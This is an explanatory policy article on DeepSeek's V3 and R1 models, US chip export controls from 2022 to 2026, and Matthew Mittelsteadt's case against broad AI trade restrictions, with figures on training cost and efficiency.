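# Matthew Mittelsteadt on DeepSeek and what it shows about export controls

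## What did DeepSeek release, and which export controls was it working under?

Matthew Mittelsteadt is a technology policy researcher who writes on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and quantum computing, and has a long-standing interest in open trade in technology. He is a research fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to its *Matt Mittelsteadt* page. He previously held a similar post at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, whose own *Matt Mittelsteadt* page also lists him as editor of *Digital Spirits*, a newsletter on AI policy. He opposes broad American export controls on AI, and he took the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of two strong language models around the turn of 2025 as a warning about US policy.

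An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the chips companies use to train AI models. The argument over DeepSeek is about how a Chinese company came so close to the best American models under those rules. It depends on how much computing power the models took and which chips DeepSeek could lawfully use.

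### V3 and its price

DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in December 2024. The model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and what it has learned is stored in numbers called parameters, or weights. V3 is an "open-weight" model, meaning that DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the other open models of the time and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

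What made the news was the price. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and counted the work in chip-hours, one chip running for one hour. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the final tuning of its answers 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the sum is:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

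That is about 57 days of running on 2,048 chips. Meta had used about eight times as many chips for Llama 3 405B, an American open-weight model, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

The $5.576 million is a notional rental cost for one successful training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company spent $1.63 billion on chip servers alone, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Both figures can be right, because the first covers two months' use of 2,048 chips and the second covers a whole stock of hardware.

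DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure includes $10,000 for tuning after the main run, so CSIS is slightly wrong to say that it leaves tuning out. But the $10,000, which covers 5,000 chip-hours, probably excludes a larger cost. DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on the written reasoning of an early model in the R1 series, and 5,000 chip-hours would hardly be enough to make that model as well.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

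Much of the saving comes from running only part of the model for each token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that DeepSeek divided large parts of the network into 256 sub-networks called experts. A small routing component scores the experts for each token and activates the top eight, alongside a shared part that handles every token. Each token uses about one eighteenth of the parameters, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the hardware running the others would sit idle, so after each training step DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

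DeepSeek also reduced the memory its model needs. To write each new token, a language model uses a set of numbers for every earlier token, which it stores to avoid recomputing them. In a long text, these numbers take up much of the chip's memory. DeepSeek stores and uses a compressed version instead, which mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the space, and chips multiply them faster. But they are less precise, and rounding errors can build up and spoil a run lasting weeks, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. DeepSeek reports that nobody had previously shown the method to work on such a large model.

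The H800's main handicap is the slow links between chips. When a company splits a model across many chips, they lose time waiting for data from each other. DeepSeek avoided nearly all of this wait by scheduling data transfers to run during calculation.

### R1

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) called it the first to publicly match the performance of OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

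DeepSeek describes the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with V3's base model, before any tuning, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which is to say by trial and reward. The model received questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each question it wrote 16 answers, and a simple program gave each one a reward r for being correct and properly laid out. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to how it compared with the rest of its group:

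A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of layout, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A common older method trains a second network, usually about as big as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that network, so training takes less computing power, which matters for a company short of chips.

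DeepSeek did not train the model on worked examples of reasoning at this stage. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, but its output became hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, tuned the model on some 800,000 samples (about 600,000 of them reasoning problems) and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

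| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (competition programming, rating) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science, %) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults, %) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
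| SimpleQA (factual recall, %) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

These figures come from DeepSeek, which took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, the kind DeepSeek had trained it on. It scored somewhat lower on science questions and much lower on simple factual questions.

In a later revision of the paper, DeepSeek added a cost for R1 of $294,000, based on 147,000 H800 chip-hours on 512 chips at the same $2 an hour. That figure excludes the cost of V3's base model, which R1 was built on, and of early experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

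DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies including them on purpose. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) says DeepSeek probably went further and used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, someone else paid part of the cost of developing V3 and R1.

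### The chip controls, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for exporting advanced computing chips to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It also announced new limits on chipmaking equipment, which took effect immediately, while the chip rules took effect on 21 October. The department said it was concerned that China used such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance.

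The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, therefore needed to get under only one limit. Its chips contain tiny fuses for switching off faulty parts, and by blowing some of these on a finished A100, Nvidia could slow the links without reducing processing power. It sold the modified chip as the A800. It adapted the newer H100 in a similar way, with some minor redesign, to make the H800. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected a special chip for China to take years, and had expected Chinese buyers to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017, in the meantime.

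Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The department didn't tighten the limits until October 2023, and for the year in between Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China. It sold a great many, and its disclosed sales to China over those twelve months passed $9 billion, though that figure includes chips with little use in AI. After October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip to fit the rules, the H20, which had far less processing power.

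On 2 December 2024 the department extended the controls to more kinds of chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It also added 140 entities to its list of restricted firms. These measures mainly targeted China's ability to build its own AI chips. They came too late to affect V3, which DeepSeek released the same month.

The last step was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, of 13 January 2025, a week before R1. It created a licence requirement for advanced chips that applied worldwide, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* explains, and it also covered the weights of some closed models. It sorted countries into three tiers:

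- Eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy almost freely, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.
- About 120 other countries faced caps. A company there could import the equivalent of some 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a country 50,000 from 2025 to 2027, or double that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. These figures come from the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).
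- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, stayed barred.

The rule therefore changed little for buyers in China. It could have affected smuggling through third countries, but that was never tested. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*.

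### Which chips did DeepSeek have?

DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm and had been buying AI chips for years before it founded DeepSeek in 2023. By mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 A100s, then the most advanced AI chips on the market, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Those purchases were legal. The usual source for the two companies' later chip holdings is SemiAnalysis, which relied on anonymous people in the industry.

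| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China | SemiAnalysis's estimate of the stock (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | until 2022 | 10,000 |
| H100 | never | 10,000 |
| H800 | until October 2023 | 10,000 |
| H20 | still legal in January 2025 | 30,000 |

The last three rows make up the "50,000 chips" that people often contrast with DeepSeek's 2,048. Even on this estimate, four fifths of those chips are types that Nvidia designed for lawful sale to China, and only the H100s would be contraband.

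There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it reports. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of its engineering choices make sense only for someone coping with slow links between chips. The University of Virginia researchers could not confirm the figure of 2,048 chips, but they calculated that DeepSeek's methods would give the reported efficiency on that hardware, and they found no technical evidence that it had evaded the controls. Their calculation is evidence against the claim by Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, that DeepSeek could not have trained its model without black-market Nvidia chips. He made the claim to the Wall Street Journal, and the Internet Governance Project (2025) quoted it in order to attack it.

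It is not known whether DeepSeek also has H100s, which it could not have bought lawfully. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s, but the company reported using 512 H800s in its paper. DeepSeek would have a strong reason to hide any H100s, since admitting to them would mean admitting to a breach of US law. Smuggled H100s were certainly available. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight H100 smuggling networks, and CSIS's industry sources described large-scale smuggling by early that year. None of this evidence links a particular shipment to DeepSeek.

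On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* puts the total fall in US technology stocks at $1 trillion.

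## What does Mittelsteadt say DeepSeek shows?

Mittelsteadt's main lesson from DeepSeek is that American developers gain from competing with foreign AI and learning from it. In a March 2025 essay published by the Cato Institute, he argued that access to foreign models could be essential to catching up if the United States ever lost its lead. Someone could accept his argument and still believe that chip controls had slowed China down.

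Some opponents of the controls make stronger claims. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the controls backfire because a lack of American chips pushes Chinese firms to develop their own. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (2026) that export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading.

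Mittelsteadt objects that trade barriers cost the United States too much. He made this argument in an essay, an interview and several short statements between March and July 2025. He did not say in any of them that DeepSeek proves the chip controls failed or that they helped China. He was then a research fellow at the Cato Institute, which now lists him as a former fellow.

### What he held before V3

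Mittelsteadt opposed broad export controls before most people had heard of DeepSeek. On 8 November 2024, three days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, he published an essay in *Digital Spirits* called "Trump's AI Choice: Compete or Control?". In the subtitle, he warned of the "critical risk" that excessive tariffs and export controls pose to America's edge in AI.

He set out the reasoning the same month in *What is and isn't concerning about China's AI surprise*, published in The Hill. The surprise in the title involved Llama, Meta's open-weight model, not DeepSeek. Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted versions of Llama for intelligence analysis and electronic warfare, and members of Congress were calling for limits on AI exports. Mittelsteadt replied that the models were out of date. They ranked 98th and 155th on Chatbot Arena, a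 public ranking of language models, and he compared the worry to fearing that China's army might find a use for Windows XP. He also suspected that the Chinese researchers had exaggerated or invented their results, perhaps to provoke a mistake in American policy.

Mittelsteadt argued more broadly that China would develop or acquire working AI whatever the United States did. He reasoned that if both sides have the technology, the one that uses it better has the advantage, and he called application "the real AI race". He thought America might be losing that race, citing a survey of industry leaders in which Chinese businesses had an 18 per cent lead in applying generative AI. The only thing he found encouraging in the Reuters story was that Chinese researchers had chosen an American product.

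V3 came out the following month and fits his prediction that China would get working AI. It fits the rest of the article much less well. He had told readers not to worry partly because the Chinese military was using old models, and he assumed that American models were better, but V3 and R1 came close to the best American ones. They are also weak evidence that China would get working AI whatever the United States did, because DeepSeek reports training on H800s, which the export rules had let it buy.

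### The essay on banning DeepSeek

Mittelsteadt's longest discussion of DeepSeek is "The Risks of AI Isolationism", which he published in his newsletter on 21 March 2025 and the Cato Institute also published. In it, he argues against two proposals to ban imports of Chinese AI and does not discuss chip controls. OpenAI had proposed on 13 March that the ban cover Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill to ban all AI developed in China.

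Mittelsteadt first argued that competition from DeepSeek had pushed Google to release Gemma 3, a model that he said roughly matched DeepSeek's performance with 3 per cent of the processing power. The figure corresponds to Google's estimate that Gemma 3 runs on one H100 where DeepSeek's models need 32, so it concerns the processing power needed to run a finished model. Google judged performance by users' votes between pairs of answers. It had released two earlier generations of Gemma in 2024, so it was clearly working on small, efficient models before R1. The release of Gemma 3 seven weeks after R1 is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek was the cause.

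His better example is distillation. DeepSeek had trained a version of Llama on answers written by R1, and Mittelsteadt pointed out that the improved Llama beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on some tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024, more than four times as much as either of them. Training on a Chinese model's output had made an American model much better at mathematics. Mittelsteadt argued that if the United States ever fell behind, it would need this freedom to study and borrow in order to catch up. But the same experiment also supports keeping Chinese developers away from American models, because it shows how much a rival can learn from outputs alone.

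Mittelsteadt also argued that American researchers cannot defend against attacks that use foreign models unless they can experiment with those models. Since Google's Big Sleep system had found a previously unknown software flaw on its own, he expected defenders to scan their code with several AI systems, each catching flaws the others missed. He accepted that DeepSeek operates under Chinese government oversight and supported keeping it off federal devices, but he preferred informed choice and checks by app stores for everyone else.

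A week earlier, Mittelsteadt (2025) had sent the White House his advice on its planned AI strategy, *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*, which mentioned neither DeepSeek nor chip controls. The trade barriers he criticised there were tariffs. He noted that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 had raised semiconductor prices by 3 to 4 per cent. He also noted that data centres cannot run without power transformers, that American factories make only a fifth of those the country uses, and that buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks for delivery.

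In the same comments, he attributed the speed of American AI to its developers' freedom from rules about ideological content. He cited the reasoning models that xAI and Anthropic had released within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released one before either of them, under Chinese censorship, which suggests that this freedom matters less than he thought.

### The market argument

His case against export controls is clearest in an interview for Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, which the libertarian magazine published shortly before the diffusion rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. It runs in four steps:

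1. Export controls close foreign markets to American companies.
2. Those are the markets "needed to reap revenue on the things that we invent".
3. Without the revenue, the United States "can't invest in R&D".
4. Without the research, "we're going to start falling behind".

The article's reporter also argues that a ban on selling powerful chips to China did not stop DeepSeek from developing R1. Mittelsteadt does not make this point in his quoted remarks.

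Mittelsteadt was talking about the diffusion rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world. After reports that the Trump administration would drop the rule, he called it a "bureaucratic mess" and its partial withdrawal "the right call" in the Cato Institute's *Trump Administration Reportedly Targeting Key AI Export Regulation*. He warned, though, that its separate limits on exporting model weights might survive. That July, in a statement on the White House's AI Action Plan, he told the Cato Institute that "America's AI success depends on foreign market access".

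Because the government never enforced the diffusion rule, nobody can measure what it would have cost. The nearest test is Nvidia's business in China, where the US government closed the market, reopened it and changed the terms several times in under two years. The test is imperfect because China is only one country, and the security case for restricting it is much stronger than for countries like Switzerland or India, so someone could reject Mittelsteadt's argument for China but accept it for the rest of the world.

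### Nvidia's sales to China, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the previous limits. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had just argued in *The H20 Problem* that exporting the chip already broke a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers, and Nvidia soon disclosed that the government agreed. The same week, a House committee published a report on DeepSeek's use of controlled Nvidia chips, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). The committee drew nearly the opposite lesson from Mittelsteadt's.

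The immediate cost to Nvidia was large. In its results for the quarter to 27 April 2025, the company reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion before the limits, another $2.5 billion of orders that it could not ship, and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and supplies it no longer had a use for. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter, for which it forecast total revenue of $45 billion. The loss as a share of what it would otherwise have expected was therefore:

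8 / (45 + 8) ≈ 15%

This is good evidence for the first step of Mittelsteadt's argument, because an export control closed a market and the company lost revenue it was about to collect.

In July 2025, the US government reversed course and decided to allow Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Castro (2025), in *Allowing Nvidia's H20 Sales to China Strengthens U.S. AI Leadership*, welcomed the decision as a "course correction", since Nvidia had built the chip to comply with the rules. David Feith, who supports the controls, criticised the reversal in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026. He pointed out that the H20's fast memory makes it useful for running AI on a large scale. But according to ITIF, the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia's products in September 2025, a month after Washington cleared the sales.

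On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 per cent going to the US government, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200, a full-strength chip, is about six times as powerful as the H20. In January 2026 the government changed its licensing policy to match and began judging applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

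By 24 February, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported more licensed buyers but still hardly any deliveries. The first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, arrived in August, after Beijing issued import licences case by case. Each company is thought to have had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

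Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that shipments had stopped again. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US government had issued new export rules the day before.

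For most of the time between September 2025 and August 2026, Washington was willing to allow at least some sales and Beijing was holding them back. Mittelsteadt's argument assumes that a market opens when the American government lifts its restrictions, and in China that was no longer true. ITIF blames the earlier controls, which it says gave Chinese chipmakers the protected market they needed. But it also writes that Beijing would rather have companies buy Chinese chips even when they are worse. If so, Beijing might eventually have pushed Nvidia out without any American controls, and the controls made that happen sooner.

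### Did the lost sales hold Nvidia back?

Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, about double that of a year earlier, as Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. The controls may still have reduced Nvidia's revenue, because demand for AI chips grew enormously elsewhere during the same period and could have more than offset lost sales in China. Measuring the loss would require knowing how much Nvidia would have sold with the Chinese market open.

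Whether more Chinese demand would have raised Nvidia's revenue depends on whether Nvidia could have supplied more chips. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought another $10 billion of chips that quarter. If Nvidia could have had them made, its revenue would have been about $126 billion. If its suppliers were already working at full capacity, those chips would have had to come from other customers' orders, and revenue would have stayed near $115.8 billion. Nvidia's reported revenue is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one is true.

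Supporters of the controls think a blocked sale to China costs Nvidia little, because another buyer is waiting. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts worried that making H200s for China would take manufacturing capacity away from chips for American customers, leaving the United States with less computing power. The supporters' view is plausible for chips that haven't been made yet, but it was false for the H20s in April 2025, which Nvidia had already built for China and had to write off. Even when supply is fixed, losing a large bidder tends to lower the price. And over several years supply isn't fixed, since Nvidia can order more capacity if it expects more customers.

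For Nvidia, the weakest step in the argument is the claim that lost revenue means less research. The company made $65.3 billion in net income in the same quarter, after paying for research. It could have lost several billion dollars of Chinese sales without cancelling any projects for lack of money. The argument is more convincing for companies with little or no profit, which must fund research with money from customers or investors. Reason named both Intel and Nvidia as firms that the controls hurt, and Intel is the better example.

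Others have made the market argument about China specifically. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", though he also had the most to sell there. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* warned that strict controls could shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. That case depended on AI progress having plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have disproved. Rapid AI progress doesn't reduce the lost sales, but it makes the computing power China would gain by buying the chips more valuable.

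### Do open products become the world's default?

Mittelsteadt made another argument for openness in The Hill, one that looks very different after DeepSeek. He wrote that the world adopted Windows, Android and iOS because they were openly accessible. Other countries then invested in them, built on them and helped to secure them, and the resulting revenue and data supported Silicon Valley's work on AI. He took Chinese researchers' use of Llama as a sign that American AI was following the same pattern.

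The comparison is loose, because Microsoft charges for Windows and Apple sells the phones that run iOS, while a company can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. Wide use of Llama would not bring Meta revenue in the same way. It could still bring influence, because programmers who build tools around a model and learn how it behaves find it harder to switch.

This mechanism isn't specific to American products, and DeepSeek gave its weights away too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out the implication early in GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat*, suggesting that while America raced to build the most powerful model, China might win the race to build cheap, useful ones that people and companies around the world would adopt.

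Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. They found that Chinese developers had overtaken American companies over the previous year, with about 17 per cent of downloads against just under 16. Downloads measure use only roughly, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test may download a model thousands of times without anyone using it.

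According to the Atlantic Council, the American start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed a letter in July 2026 that cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network. Nearly half of those surveyed used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered open models from every country and did not measure use by customers outside that network. The signatories argued against cutting American start-ups off from models available abroad, much as Mittelsteadt had sixteen months earlier.

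If openness decides which models the world builds on, DeepSeek strengthens Mittelsteadt's case against restricting American open models, because foreign developers who could not get Llama would have a good Chinese alternative. It supports selling chips to China much less, because a Chinese company with more Nvidia chips could train better open models and give those away too.

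## Do efficient Chinese models show that restricting chips does not work?

Export controls limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use. Sceptics argue that this does not hold China back, because DeepSeek came close to the best American models with little computing power.

The conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises. Whether the controls held DeepSeek back depends on what it would have built with more chips, and its results with 2,048 H800s don't show that.

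### The scarcity argument

John Villasenor, who writes on technology policy for the Brookings Institution, published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) nine days after R1. He argued that engineers with unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, while DeepSeek's engineers had limited chips and so looked for efficient ways to train. In his view, the controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese AI. He also expected China to make leading chips eventually, and then to have both the chips and the efficient methods. Like Mittelsteadt, he would rather the US focus on advancing faster than on slowing China down, but Mittelsteadt's texts on DeepSeek don't contain the scarcity argument.

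Part of it is right. DeepSeek worked hard to hide the H800's slow links, which it would hardly have done with better chips. Even the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) concedes that the controls forced DeepSeek to search for tricks. But the savings must also outweigh the computing power that the company lost. Suppose a company has a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have, and the pressure makes it twice as efficient:

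1/10 × 2 = 1/5

If an AI lab has a tenth of the computing power and becomes twice as efficient as it would have been with plenty of chips, it is still five times worse off. To break even, it would have to become ten times as efficient. As the Foundation for American Innovation points out, nobody thinks Meta or OpenAI would gain by giving up 90 per cent of their computing power.

Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim gave a similar reply in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025). They argued that if having less computing power led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. This isn't decisive, because start-ups also lack money, data and staff. Their better argument is that finding an efficient method takes many failed experiments, each of which uses chips. DeepSeek could experiment on 10,000 A100s it had from before the controls, so its efficiency may owe as much to those chips as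 to the later shortage.

### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Villasenor also assumes that V3's low cost needs a special explanation. Dario Amodei denied this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. Amodei runs Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the models V3 nearly matched. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, which he thought accounted for another twofold drop, so a cost about eight times lower would be "on trend".

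Eight times V3's notional $5.6 million is about $45 million, which is consistent with Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" for training Sonnet. But he chose most of these numbers himself and did not give Sonnet's exact cost. V3 also beat Sonnet in mathematics and competition programming, so whether it is "weaker" depends on the test. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stricter export controls before R1 came out.

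There is some independent support for the fourfold rate. RAND reports that better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. Over one year that makes:

2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 2.83 × 1.41 = 4.0

If V3 was roughly on trend, it isn't evidence that scarcity produced an exceptional leap in efficiency. It also isn't evidence that the controls were working, since a company with no chip shortage could have followed the same trend.

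### When did the controls begin to bite?

Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that real restrictions began only in October 2023, when the US government stopped sales of the H800. For DeepSeek's purposes the H800 performed much like the H100, so V3 was a test of a rule that still let Chinese companies buy a comparable chip. Those companies were also still using data centres they had filled before the rules tightened. Heim and Huang expected them to have difficulty later, when they needed to replace their chips or add more.

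RAND's figures give a rough estimate of the effect of an earlier ban. The H100 has 6.7 times the processing power of the H20. Training V3 took 57 days, but on 2,048 H20s it would have taken more than a year, ignoring differences in memory and links. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 14,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had 30,000 by early 2025, so even a well-drafted rule might have delayed V3 rather than prevented it.

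In an interview that Heim and Huang quote, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." This is good evidence that the chip shortage hurt DeepSeek, though it doesn't show how much. Liang knew his company's needs and had nothing obvious to gain by telling Washington that its policy worked.

Heim and Huang also cite Liang for a fourfold disadvantage in computing power, but he was describing worse methods, which export controls on chips don't directly cause. He estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power to match foreign results, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data.

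### What else the chips are for

Chips are used to run models as well as to train them. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, where Mittelsteadt had also worked, thought the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score, because R1's training method was an idea that other people could discover. He thought the controls limit how many people China can serve with its models, and that most of the economic and military benefit comes from wide use.

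Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing power to run models, even before reasoning models, which need more computing power for each answer. Developers also use models' answers to train later models, so a shortage of chips for running models can slow research too.

This defence makes it harder to refute the controls by pointing to a model's benchmark scores, but it also narrows what the controls can achieve. A government needs to run a model on an enormous scale to watch its whole population, but a small team looking for flaws in an enemy's software may need only a few copies. Heim and Huang accept that the controls do less against such small-scale uses.

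Ball supported chip controls but was critical of other parts of American AI policy. He complained that only Meta was releasing leading American open-weight models, and that Congress had nearly passed a bill allowing the Commerce Department to ban such releases. He expected state legislatures to overwhelm developers with conflicting laws, with as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025. He also warned that the diffusion rule might drive countries such as Malaysia towards Chinese chips. He and Mittelsteadt shared nearly all the same concerns, except about chips for China.

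### Why both camps can cite the same result

Suppose American developers have ten units of computing power and Chinese developers have one. Both stocks stay fixed, both sides get every improvement in methods at the same moment, and a model's ability depends only on computing power multiplied by efficiency. If efficiency doubles every eight months, which is the same as computing needs halving, the position develops like this:

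| Months from now | American effective computing power | Chinese effective computing power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 27 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The Chinese side needs a tenfold gain to reach the present American level, so the delay is:

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months

If efficiency instead grew sixfold a year, the delay would be:

12 × ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 15 months

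The rate is uncertain. The Foundation for American Innovation gives a range of 5 to 14 months for each doubling, which would put the delay between 17 and 47 months.

When the Chinese model arrives in month 27, a sceptic can correctly say that China now has what the controls were supposed to deny it, and a supporter can correctly reply that the Americans are still ten times ahead. They want different things from the policy. The controls give someone who fears a specific ability, such as designing a weapon, only 27 months to prepare, but they give someone who cares about the balance of power a lead that lasts as long as the difference in chips.

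The formula also implies that stricter controls would gain only limited time. Raising the ratio from ten to twenty adds one doubling time, or eight months.

Real models have not fit these assumptions. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 141.6 on the index, and DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scores 141.8. Epoch estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to develop the Claude model and that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, about an eighth as many. If efficiency doubled every eight months, DeepSeek should have needed about two years to make up an eightfold difference, but it took three months.

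DeepSeek may have had better methods than Anthropic, or learned from American models' answers, or the index may miss things Claude does better. But a chip shortage isn't needed to explain such efficiency. That August OpenAI, which had no comparable shortage, released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scores 139.6 on the index and took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

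American companies made every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's index. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

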